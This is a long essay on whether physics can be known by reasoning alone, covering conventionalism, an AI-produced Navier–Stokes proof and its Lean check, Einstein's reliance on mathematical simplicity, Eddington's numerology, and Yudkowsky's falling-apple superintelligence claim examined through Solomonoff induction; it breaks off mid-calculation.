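He was wrong about the physicists, but his logical point has lasted better. Physicists can write Einstein's equations as the theory of a field that stretches rods and slows clocks in flat space and time, and can get 1.75 arcseconds from it. The flat background then has no detectable effect, so most physicists see no reason to believe in it. The flat background also becomes awkward if space closes on itself like the surface of a sphere. A traveller who went straight ahead would eventually return to her starting point, and someone who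 insisted on Euclidean geometry would have to say that she had reached a different place exactly like it.

Einstein accepted that in principle we can test geometry and physics only in combination. We still have to test the combination, because we cannot work out by reasoning alone whether starlight will shift by 0.87 or 1.75 arcseconds, however we describe the result. If Euclidean geometry is true by convention, we know it because we decided how to use some words, as Kripke's speaker knows the length of the metre bar.

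Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who had attended Einstein's lectures, tried to keep more of Kant's view. In a 1920 book, he argued that Kant had conflated two meanings of "a priori": true for all time, and constitutive of the objects of knowledge. A principle is constitutive in this sense if it must be in place before a theory can describe anything in the world. For example, nobody can test whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees without a rule for which physical things count as straight lines. Reichenbach kept the second meaning and gave up the first, since experience can lead scientists to replace even these principles.

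Reichenbach was surely right that we need such rules. But the philosopher Moritz Schlick asked how they differed from Poincaré's conventions, and Reichenbach soon began calling them definitions himself.

The American philosopher Michael Friedman revived the idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). He pointed out that Newton's law of gravity describes accelerations, and that we need the laws of motion to say what a planet is accelerating relative to. So besides being very well confirmed, the laws of motion give the law of gravity definite content. According to Friedman, the equivalence principle plays a similar role in general relativity, by specifying that freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths in curved spacetime. When scientists replace one framework with another, he thought, philosophical reflection guides them as well as experiment, as it guided Einstein.

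Friedman intended this partly as an answer to Quine, who thought that experience tests all our beliefs together and that some are merely harder to give up. Friedman's example does show a difference, since one law can depend on another for its meaning without the reverse being true. The MICROSCOPE satellite is a harder case for him, because it tested the equivalence principle, which he considers a precondition for testing general relativity. Friedman can reply that the test makes sense within a broader framework in which weight might not be proportional to mass, and that Einstein gave a well-tested fact a new role. This seems right as history, but it makes the principle a priori only in the sense that a particular theory presupposes it. Physicists' reasons for believing the principle include Eötvös's balance experiments and a great deal of other evidence, so it is not justified independently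 of experience.

### A theorem about fluids

Einstein's distinction also applies to a much newer proof. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

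*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) claimed on 8 September that an unreleased AI model had settled the problem. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, found a proof some 88 hours after the company launched the first. According to the theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that spins faster and faster as it shrinks to a point. The Clay Institute's prize rules allow the outside force, but the theorem leaves open whether speeds can also grow without limit in a fluid with no such force.

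OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. This check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They had more trouble with the 166 pages of prose. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was correct but said they had learned little from it.

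In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. For instance, to bound a function in one lemma, the written proof uses four more derivatives than it controls, while the Lean proof uses five and a different sum. They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but not the written proof's argument for it, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

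Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Around the start of December, the solution was still less confidently verified than a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed on 20 November to have proved the version with no outside force, but they did not release a data file that others need to check the proof.

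The case for OpenAI's other results is more mixed. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Many of the manuscripts had not been verified by anyone outside the company when they were released, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI warned that those without a formal check might contain errors.

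### What the water will do

Suppose the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct. It does not follow that water can move infinitely fast. In OpenAI's construction, the radius of the vortex shrinks in proportion to the square root of the time remaining. For water, if we set the constants that the proof leaves open to one, the radius is about

√(10⁻⁶ × t) metres,

where t is the number of seconds left and 10⁻⁶ is water's viscosity divided by its density, in metric units. A millionth of a second before the end, the radius is a thousandth of a millimetre. When 10⁻¹³ seconds remain, it is 0.3 nanometres, about the width of one water molecule, and there is no longer a fluid for the equations to describe. The speed by then is about three kilometres per second, twice the speed of sound in water, although the equations assume that the fluid cannot be compressed. Real water would probably stop obeying them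 even earlier. The pressure falls towards the centre of a vortex, and at speeds of around ten metres per second it can fall so low that the water turns to vapour, as it does behind a ship's propeller.

A molecule could not reach infinite speed in any other way either. If the total energy is E, a molecule of mass m cannot move faster than √(2E/m), even if it has all of that energy. OpenAI made the same point less formally, saying that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast and that one would have to follow its particles to continue the description. The theorem shows that the equations cannot describe every possible flow exactly, which chemists already knew because water consists of molecules.

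The proof gives engineers no new reason to distrust the equations for an aircraft wing either. They trust the equations in that use because the predictions match measured flows. Physicists likewise already trusted Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, because its predictions agreed with experiments to great accuracy before anyone had proved it mathematically sound. OpenAI announced in October that a model had done so, and a committee of five physicists accepted the result in November. But the physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, thinks this proof is unlikely to change how physicists work.

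Mathematicians can also try to connect the fluid equations to particles. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma started with small hard spheres that collide and derived the Navier–Stokes equations for their large-scale motion. Other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the work when Spektrum's *Nach 125 Jahren ist Hilberts sechstes Problem gelöst* described it. The derivation would explain why a continuous fluid is a good approximation to many particles. But water molecules, unlike hard spheres, are bent and attract one another, and at zero degrees they lock together into ice. Hard spheres can also form a crystal if they fill about half the available space, but that crystal is denser than the fluid it forms from, whereas ice is less dense than water.

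## Einstein and Eddington: mathematics as a guide to physics

In 1921 Einstein told a Berlin audience that, insofar as the propositions of mathematics are certain, they do not refer to reality. By 1933 he sounded much more like a rationalist. In *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934), the text of an Oxford lecture, he wrote that nature is "the realization of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas" and that in a certain sense "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed".

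Einstein still thought that physicists need experiments. In the same lecture he said that pure logic gives us no knowledge of the empirical world, and that only experience can show whether a piece of mathematics is useful in physics. His claim was about where theories come from. He thought that nobody can deduce the basic laws from observations, so physicists have to invent them, and that they can find the right ones by looking for the simplest mathematics. He also advised his listeners to ignore what theoretical physicists say about their methods and watch what they do, so it is fair to check his claim against his own career.

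### Special relativity, up to one constant

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity relates the distances and times measured by observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another. Most of the theory follows from very general assumptions.

Suppose a man in Huygens' boat glides past a woman on the bank at speed v, and both start their clocks as he passes. When her clock shows t, a fish jumps at a distance x from her in the direction the boat is moving. Before Einstein, nearly everyone would have said that the man measures the distance as x' = x − vt and the time as t' = t. De Lange and Raab (2026), in *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*, ask which other formulas are possible if space and time are uniform and the same laws hold for both observers.

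If space and time are uniform, the formulas can contain only fixed multiples of x and t, since otherwise the length of a plank could depend on where it lay. So the man's distance is

x' = γ(x − vt),

where γ is a number that may depend on the speed. To the man, the woman moves backwards at speed v. Since the same laws hold for both of them, x = γ(x' + vt'), with the same γ. Combining the two equations gives the man's time:

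t' = γ(t − Kvx), where K = (1 − 1/γ²)/v².

K might still depend on the speed, but a third observer shows that it does not. If a duck swims at speed u relative to the bank, its speed relative to the boat is (u − v)/(1 − Kuv), with the K that belongs to v. The boat's speed relative to the duck is (v − u)/(1 − Kuv), with the K that belongs to u. These two speeds must be equal and opposite, so K is the same for both. The formulas are therefore

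x' = (x − vt)/√(1 − Kv²) and t' = (t − Kvx)/√(1 − Kv²),

and only K remains unknown.

If K is zero, these are the formulas of Newton's physics. If K is positive, there is a top speed, 1/√K, which is the same for every observer, and speeds combine as (u + v)/(1 + Kuv). Einstein's theory has K = 1/c², where c is the speed of light, so two speeds of 0.5c combine to (0.5c + 0.5c)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8c. If K is negative, two large speeds to the right can combine into a speed to the left. De Lange and Raab point out that this strange result involves no contradiction, and that the same is true of the strange theorems Saccheri derived by denying Euclid's fifth postulate.

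The value of K can be found by experiment, though not by reasoning alone. In 1851 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water. Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is about 1.33. According to the rule for combining speeds, water flowing at speed v should make the light faster by about v(1 − Kc²/n²). If v were 7 metres per second and K were zero, the light would gain the full 7 metres per second. Fizeau's results fitted a gain of v(1 − 1/n²), or about 3 metres per second, so K is 1/c² to within the error of the experiment.

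An experiment with two parallel wires can determine the sign of K. In the theory that de Lange and Raab derive, the magnetic force between the wires is proportional to K. If K were negative, wires with currents in the same direction would repel each other, and if K were zero, they would exert no magnetic force on each other. André-Marie Ampère found in the 1820s that they attract each other, so K is positive.

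The British physicist Frederick Lindemann used to say that scientists could have reached relativity "by pure logic soon after Isaac Newton". De Lange and Raab think this is reasonable, because Newton's successors had the algebra, the relativity principle and Saccheri's technique of changing a postulate to see what follows. Newton's successors could have derived the formulas containing K, but they would have had no good reason to think that K was anything but zero. The Earth goes round the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, and according to Einstein's formulas a clock moving at that speed loses about a sixth of a second a year, far less than anyone could then have noticed. A preference for simplicity would also have favoured zero, the simplest value. Vladimir Ignatowski was the first to derive the formulas in this way, in 1910, when physicists already knew which value of K they wanted.

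Einstein had a great deal of experimental evidence to work from when he developed special relativity, even though his 1905 paper reads like a deduction from two postulates. He reached the theory through electricity, and Giacomini (2025) describes the measurements behind it in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*. The equations that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s give the speed of electromagnetic waves in terms of two measured constants, and it turned out to be the speed of light. Most physicists took this to be the speed relative to an ether that fills space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing light beams at right angles. They expected the pattern of bright and dark fringes to shift by several tenths of a fringe as they turned the apparatus, but saw far less.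 In 1903 Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble looked for a twist in a charged capacitor hanging from a fine wire and found none. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already used t' = t − vx/c² in 1895 as a "local time" for moving systems.

### What went into general relativity

Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with a top speed, so Einstein needed a new theory of gravity. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, lists the requirements he set for it:

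- It had to agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak.
- It had to conserve energy and momentum.
- It had to make uniform gravity equivalent to acceleration in the spacetime of special relativity. This is possible only if all bodies fall alike, as Eötvös's balance had shown.
- Its equations had to keep the same form whatever coordinates people use to label places and times. Einstein hoped that this would extend the relativity of motion to acceleration.

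The fourth requirement is mathematical, though Einstein had a physical reason for it. The other three summarise centuries of observations of planets, falling bodies and light.

In 1912 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced his friend Einstein to the mathematics of curved spaces. A surviving notebook shows that Einstein then used two methods. He either wrote down equations that met the physical requirements and checked whether they kept their form in other coordinates, or took equations that were sure to keep their form and checked the physics. The two methods agreed on the conservation of energy and momentum, and he wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page.

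Einstein's physical requirements for the field equations, which specify how matter curves spacetime, seemed to conflict with the mathematical requirement that the equations keep the same form in all coordinates. He considered equations very close to the right ones but rejected them because he thought they conflicted with Newton's theory. According to Norton, his main mistake was to assume that space must be exactly flat where gravity is weak. It can be slightly curved, as the eclipse photographs of 1919 later indicated. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a theory that met the physical requirements but not the mathematical one.

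The 1913 theory was also wrong about Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 of them. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859. The 1913 theory gave about 18. Einstein put up with this for a while, but in September 1915 he discovered that his equations failed even for rotating coordinates, and he went back to the ones he had abandoned. On 18 November he presented his new result for Mercury:

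6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit,

where a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e measures how elongated its orbit is. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein told a friend that he was beside himself with joy for several days. He presented the final field equations a week later.

Einstein had known for years that Mercury's perihelion advances 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian theory explains, so he did not predict the figure. But every quantity in his formula had been measured for other reasons, so he could not adjust any of them to make the result match.

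Einstein also worked in constant contact with collaborators, competitors and friends rather than alone, as *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) stresses. One competitor, Hilbert, was so close to the same equations in November 1915 that Einstein feared losing the credit for them.

### How Einstein came to trust simplicity

Norton argues that Einstein learned his faith in simple mathematics from this episode. He did not have it before. Early in 1912 the physicist Max Abraham published a theory of gravity that took Newton's equations and added a fourth coordinate in the most obvious way. Einstein admitted that its beauty had "bluffed" him for fourteen days. He then told several colleagues it was untenable, and complained to one that Abraham had made it "out of nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty".

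After 1915, Einstein thought he had lost nearly three years by not trusting the mathematics. In his autobiographical notes, he wrote that the field equations follow almost completely from a few formal conditions: spacetime has four dimensions, a mathematical object called a symmetric tensor describes its structure, and the equations keep their form in all coordinates.

He was nearly right. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that only two constants remain free if we also require the equations to contain no more than second derivatives, as is usual, and to conserve energy and momentum. One is the strength of gravity, which has to be measured. The other is the cosmological constant, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up if it is positive. Einstein introduced it in 1917 and later dropped it, partly because the equations are simpler without it. In 1998 astronomers found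 that the expansion is speeding up, and most of them now explain this by a small positive cosmological constant, so the simplest value, zero, was probably wrong here too.

It is also unclear whether mathematics led Einstein to the right equations in 1915. The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn have argued that he returned to them mainly by adjusting the physics of his 1913 theory, and only later remembered this as a triumph of mathematics. Even if he remembered correctly, a false belief about weak gravity had misled him, so he might equally have concluded that he should check his physical assumptions more carefully.

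Norton also has doubts about the general claim. Many successful theories look simple, but mathematicians often develop the notation to suit a theory after physicists have found it. Quantum mechanics began as a clumsy mixture of old and new ideas and became elegant only after years of further work. Some true theories may also be complicated in any notation we have, and we would be less likely to have discovered those. Finally, one success cannot show whether a method is good or was just lucky.

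### Thirty years of unified field theories

From the 1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein used the method again to look for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism.

Einstein had seen an early attempt fail. In 1918 the German mathematician Hermann Weyl extended the geometry of general relativity so that it seemed to include electromagnetism. Einstein called it a grand intellectual achievement "except for the agreement with reality". In Weyl's theory, the rate of a clock depends on where it has been. Atoms behave like clocks, so hydrogen atoms with different histories would give out light of different colours, but they do not. Physicists later reused Weyl's mathematics with great success in quantum theory, but Weyl could not tell from its beauty what it would be useful for.

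In the Oxford lecture, Einstein presented some of his recent work as a success. He and Walther Mayer had found mathematical objects called semivectors, whose simplest equations seemed to explain why there are two kinds of particle with opposite charges and different masses, the electron and the proton. In 1934 the physicist Valentine Bargmann showed that these equations amount to two separate copies of the equation Paul Dirac had already found for the electron. Physicists later discovered that the proton is made of smaller particles, while the electron, as far as anyone knows, is not, so the two are not a natural pair.

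The other attempts did no better. In 1928 Einstein announced a theory based on a new notion of parallel lines. He dropped it about two years later; Wolfgang Pauli had predicted he would do so within a year. From 1945 Einstein worked on his last theory, which did not require the tensor that describes spacetime to be symmetric. In 1953 the physicist Joseph Callaway calculated that the ordinary electric force would not act on charged particles in this theory.

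The American Physical Society attributes Einstein's failure partly to his rejection of quantum mechanics and says he became absorbed in formal mathematics instead of following his physical intuition. He also made little use of what experimenters were finding about the two nuclear forces.

I think a further difference matters at least as much: he had no equivalent of equal fall.

Gravity makes all bodies accelerate alike, so Einstein could treat it as a feature of spacetime rather than of the bodies. He could not treat electromagnetism the same way, because how a body accelerates in an electromagnetic field depends on its charge and mass. When he tried to unify the two, he had to choose between four dimensions and five, or between symmetric and non-symmetric tensors, largely by taste.

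### Eddington's 136 and 137

Eddington hoped to work out even the constants of physics by reasoning. The most famous is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force between particles. It is a pure number, so its value is the same whether we use metres or feet. Its inverse is about 137.

Eddington thought that the basic laws of physics reflect the way physicists observe, so they could be derived by studying its methods. He compared this to a man who fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is smaller than two inches. Anyone who examines the net could reach this "law" without looking at the catch. The argument resembles Kant's about space. But someone has to measure the holes in the net, and it is much less clear what corresponds to the net in physics.

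In 1929 Eddington argued roughly as follows. Dirac's theory of the electron involves 16 basic quantities. For two electrons we need a table with 16 rows and 16 columns, and if the table is symmetric, it has

16 × 17 / 2 = 136

independent entries. He concluded that the inverse of the fine-structure constant is exactly 136. Cook (2018), in *Physical constants in Python*, says that he revised his number when the constant began to look like 1/137. Eddington's reason for the extra 1 was that two electrons are indistinguishable, which he thought gave the pair one more way to vary. The North Coast Journal reports that this earned him the nickname "Arthur Adding-one".

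*Calculating the fine structure constant, part 2*, a blog post by motionmountain, gives two of the best recent measurements of the constant's inverse. A group at the Sorbonne found 137.035999206, and one at Northwestern University found 137.035999166, each with an uncertainty of about one or two in the eighth decimal place. Eddington's 137 is wrong by 0.036, more than two million times the uncertainty. Physicists have also learned that the constant changes with energy. In very energetic collisions its inverse is about 128, so there is no obvious reason why the inverse should be a whole number at low energies.

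He treated the masses of particles in the same way. He took the masses of the proton and electron to be proportional to the two solutions of

10m² − 136m + 1 = 0,

whose ratio is 1,847.6. The measured ratio is 1,836.15. He later replaced the 1 in the equation by (137/136) to the power of 5/6, which gives 1,836.34. This is impressively close until we ask how many other powers he could have tried.

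Eddington also claimed to know how many protons there are in the universe. Weisstein's *Eddington Number* gives the figure as 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.575 × 10⁷⁹. Nobody can check this by counting. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains very roughly 10⁸⁰ protons, but Eddington's argument has no clear connection to that part of the universe, and the whole may be infinite.

In 1931 three young physicists, Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler, published a parody in a German scientific journal, whose editor took it seriously. They "derived" the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees, from the fine-structure constant, as −(2 × 137 − 1). The arithmetic works as well as Eddington's, but the result depends on the Celsius scale, which people based on the freezing and boiling of water, so no argument about electrons could explain it.

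### Coherence with the physics of 1900

A more cautious theorist might give up on beauty and prefer theories that fit what physicists have already tested. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, turn this preference into a rule for prior probabilities. They list the well-tested principles of current physics, count how many a new theory breaks without independent reason, and multiply its prior by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) for each violation.

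They then apply the rule to general relativity. Their list of principles for 1900 includes absolute time, the old formulas for moving observers, Euclidean space and gravity that acts instantly. General relativity breaks all four, so its prior gets a factor of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. By 1915 special relativity had replaced several of these principles. Newton's gravity breaks at least two of the new principles and general relativity breaks none, so the rule favours general relativity by at least e², or about 7 to 1.

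Mercury shows how much this could matter. Suppose a follower of Newton expects some unexplained shift, perhaps from unseen matter, and thinks any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds equally likely. Suppose also that the measurement has an error of about 1 arcsecond. (The range and the error are invented for illustration.) Einstein's theory predicts 43, which makes the observed value about 40 times as probable under his theory as under Newton's. Someone with the priors of 1915 should favour Einstein by about 300 to 1, while someone with the priors of 1900 gets odds of 0.018 × 40 ≈ 0.7 and should still slightly prefer Newton.

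Jimenez and colleagues conclude that we must use the principles that are best supported at the time. This is sensible advice, but it was hard to follow in 1900, when physicists still disagreed about what Michelson and Morley's result meant, thirteen years after it appeared. The count of principles is also somewhat arbitrary. Absolute time and the old formulas for moving observers are arguably one principle, and counting them once raises the factor from 0.018 to 0.05.

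Their example of parity raises a similar difficulty. Until 1956 most physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, and a list that included this principle would have counted against the theory that they do. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that the decay of radioactive cobalt does distinguish them. Jimenez and colleagues reply that nobody had tested the principle for the force involved, so it should not have been on the list. That is true, but the same reply would excuse the King of Siam's mistake about water, since he had never tested his belief in a cold winter.

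### Can theorists assess string theory without experiments?

String theory, the best-known attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory, describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Physicists would probably need an accelerator about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider to see the strings directly, but many theorists still have a good deal of confidence in the theory.

The philosopher Richard Dawid defended them in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none that work as well, that string theory has explained things it was not designed to explain, and that earlier theories with these two advantages, such as the standard model of particle physics, went on to pass experimental tests.

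Dawid and two colleagues later used probability theory to show that failing to find alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that only a few theories could fit what we know. In this example, string theory has a 90 per cent chance of being true if there are few such theories and a 10 per cent chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 26 per cent. Suppose also that physicists were certain to find no alternative if there are few, and 60 per cent likely to find none if there are many, because the problem is hard. Once they have found none, string theory's chance of being true rises to about 34 per cent. The evidence is weak if physicists would probably have found no alternative anyway.

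In 1900, after two centuries of work on gravity, physicists had no satisfactory alternative to Newton's theory, so the argument that a lack of alternatives supports a theory would have supported Newton's. String theory also seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes, often put at 10⁵⁰⁰, each with its own particles and forces. Even if string theory has no rivals, a theorist may be unable to tell which version of it describes our world.

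The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk attacked this way of assessing theories in *Nature* in December 2014. They thought physicists who relaxed the demand for experimental tests would damage public trust in science. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and wrote that if the answer is none, the theory is not scientific.

This is a little unfair to Dawid, who agrees that experiments are the final test of a theory and claims only that theorists can have reasonable confidence in it before then. His third argument even relies on experiments, since it appeals to past theories that passed their tests. His best example is the Higgs particle, which theorists proposed in 1964 and most came to expect before the collider found it in 2012. But many of the same theorists also thought supersymmetry elegant and hard to replace, and they expected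 the collider to find the partner particles it predicts, but so far it has found none.

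## The superintelligence and the falling apple

The physicists who expected supersymmetry could draw on more than a century of experiments, but the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would need almost none. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a Bayesian superintelligence, a mind that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and is far more intelligent than any human. He wrote that, if connected to a webcam, it would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might still rank below Newton's mechanics, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Yudkowsky added that the machine might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

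How much physics could a perfect reasoner learn from three pictures of an apple?

### Four million bits

The claim is the moral of a short story. In a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests, stars begin to flicker. One star changes each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people write the changes down as a string of 1s and 0s, or bits. They notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, as if someone were sending a picture row by row. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, they have 256 rows, or

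32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

After years of work, people have two leading theories, one of which is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. To test these, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years later. The objects have moved slightly, which fits the five-dimensional theory, and physicists start looking for laws of motion. They have to make major changes after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

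These people learn a lot from very little data, but they have already studied their own world for centuries and can use its mathematics, physics and computers. Later in the story, before they build anything in the aliens' world, they also read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn from the experiments described there.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. A new bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. If hypotheses with half of the probability predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0, either result removes half. If 99 per cent predict a 1, then a 1 removes 1 per cent and a 0 removes 99 per cent, so the average is

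0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98 per cent.

This is why the fifth picture taught people so little, although it had as many bits as the first.

The limit is very high. Four million bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2 to the power of 4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. A small webcam image, 640 pixels by 480 with 24 bits per pixel, has over seven million bits. Yudkowsky is therefore right that we cannot dismiss his claim by saying that three frames contain too few bits, so we have to look at what the bits are about.

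### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky compares real reasoners with an ideal one that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. Imagine every possible computer program, each written as a string of bits. Some of these programs print a sequence that begins with the data seen so far, which we can call x. The formula in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) adds up their weights:

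M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

A program's weight, 2^(−length), is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. This weighting is a simplicity prior, which gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions a higher prior probability.

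Someone who reasons in this way can learn from past loaves to expect that bread will nourish. If 1 stands for a loaf that nourishes and 0 for one that doesn't, a very short program can print 1s for ever. A program that switches to 0 after a particular loaf usually has to be longer because it must specify which loaf. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as the run of 1s gets longer.

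The method also needs very little data. Suppose a predictor loses 1 point if it gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2, 2 points for 1/4, 3 points for 1/8 and so on. If a program of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) would print the whole sequence, Solomonoff's method loses at most 8,000 points in total, even if the sequence never ends. One of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of code. If so, the theory is small compared with three webcam frames, which have about 22 million bits.

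But the guarantee covers only predicting the next bit, and a reasoner can do that perfectly without finding the right law. If two laws predict the same pixels, preferring the wrong one doesn't make the method's predictions any less accurate.

Nobody can build a machine that carries out Solomonoff's method exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some program could learn to predict every sequence a computer can generate. We could then write a second program that runs the first one at each step and prints whichever bit the first one gives the lower probability. The second program's output is a sequence a computer can generate, but the first program never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it does not learn to predict that sequence.

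Programmers can approximate Solomonoff's method as closely as they like if they have enough time, but in general they cannot tell how close they are. A program that has run for a year without printing anything might print the right sequence tomorrow, and no general procedure can determine whether it will. Yudkowsky treats the method only as a theoretical ceiling. He would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close to it, though he says he does not trust himself to set limits on such a mind.

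### What calculation cannot add

Locke thought that people need experience to learn how gold behaves, and something similar is true even of an ideal reasoner. Suppose theories A and B give the three frames exactly the same probability. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | frames) / P(B | frames) = P(A) / P(B) × P(frames | A) / P(frames | B).

The last fraction is 1, so the frames do not change the odds. A faster computer does not help, because any program that receives the same frames in worlds A and B will do the same thing with them. More generally, a calculation's result cannot contain more information about the world than the data and the prior that went into it. Information theorists call the part about data the data-processing inequality.

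People learn from calculations, which may seem to contradict this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) says that the usual theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and argues that computation can create information for observers with less. For example, astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit, but Einstein did not know that the measurements supported his theory until he had worked out what it predicted. A mind with unlimited computing power would have seen this at once. But no amount of calculation would have told Einstein how Mercury moves if nobody had observed it.

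Yudkowsky agrees that knowledge requires observation. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), he derives this from physics. Maxwell imagined a demon who operates a gate between two containers of gas. If the demon lets fast molecules pass only one way and slow ones only the other, one container heats up and the other cools down, and the temperature difference could drive an engine. But the demon has to know which molecules are fast. If it could find out without interacting with them, it could turn the heat of lukewarm gas into useful work with no other change, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Yudkowsky concludes that "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it." He sets aside logical truths as a complication.

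"Observe" has to include indirect observation here. If someone tears a photograph in half and posts the halves to two people, each can tell a good deal about the other half without seeing it. Similarly, a video of an apple could tell a superintelligence about planets it has never seen. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is therefore consistent with his essay, provided the video would look different if the law of gravity were different.

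### Two apples and a breeze

Fifteen years later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the video would look the same. Titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would give the AI a good reason to take general relativity seriously, not just that it could produce the equations, which even a monkey with a typewriter could do by accident.

titotal grants that an AI could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two of them, points near its centre would move further across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But later frames would mostly repeat what the AI already knew. More detail might not help either: a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing useful with its lens cap on.

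Three frames say rather little even about how the apple falls. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, the apple falls further in the second interval than in the first by

9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres,

or 11 millimetres. Suppose that the picture is 1,000 pixels high and shows one metre, so that each pixel covers a millimetre. An error of one pixel in each position produces an error of about 2.4 millimetres in this difference, which is more than a fifth of it. Three positions also give only one value for the acceleration, so the AI would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. And nobody has told it how long a frame lasts or how wide a pixel is.

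According to Newton, all masses attract one another. In a video of two falling apples, however, both accelerate downwards and neither seems to move towards the other, which titotal thinks would count against Newton's law for a viewer who knew nothing about the Earth. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force between them is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

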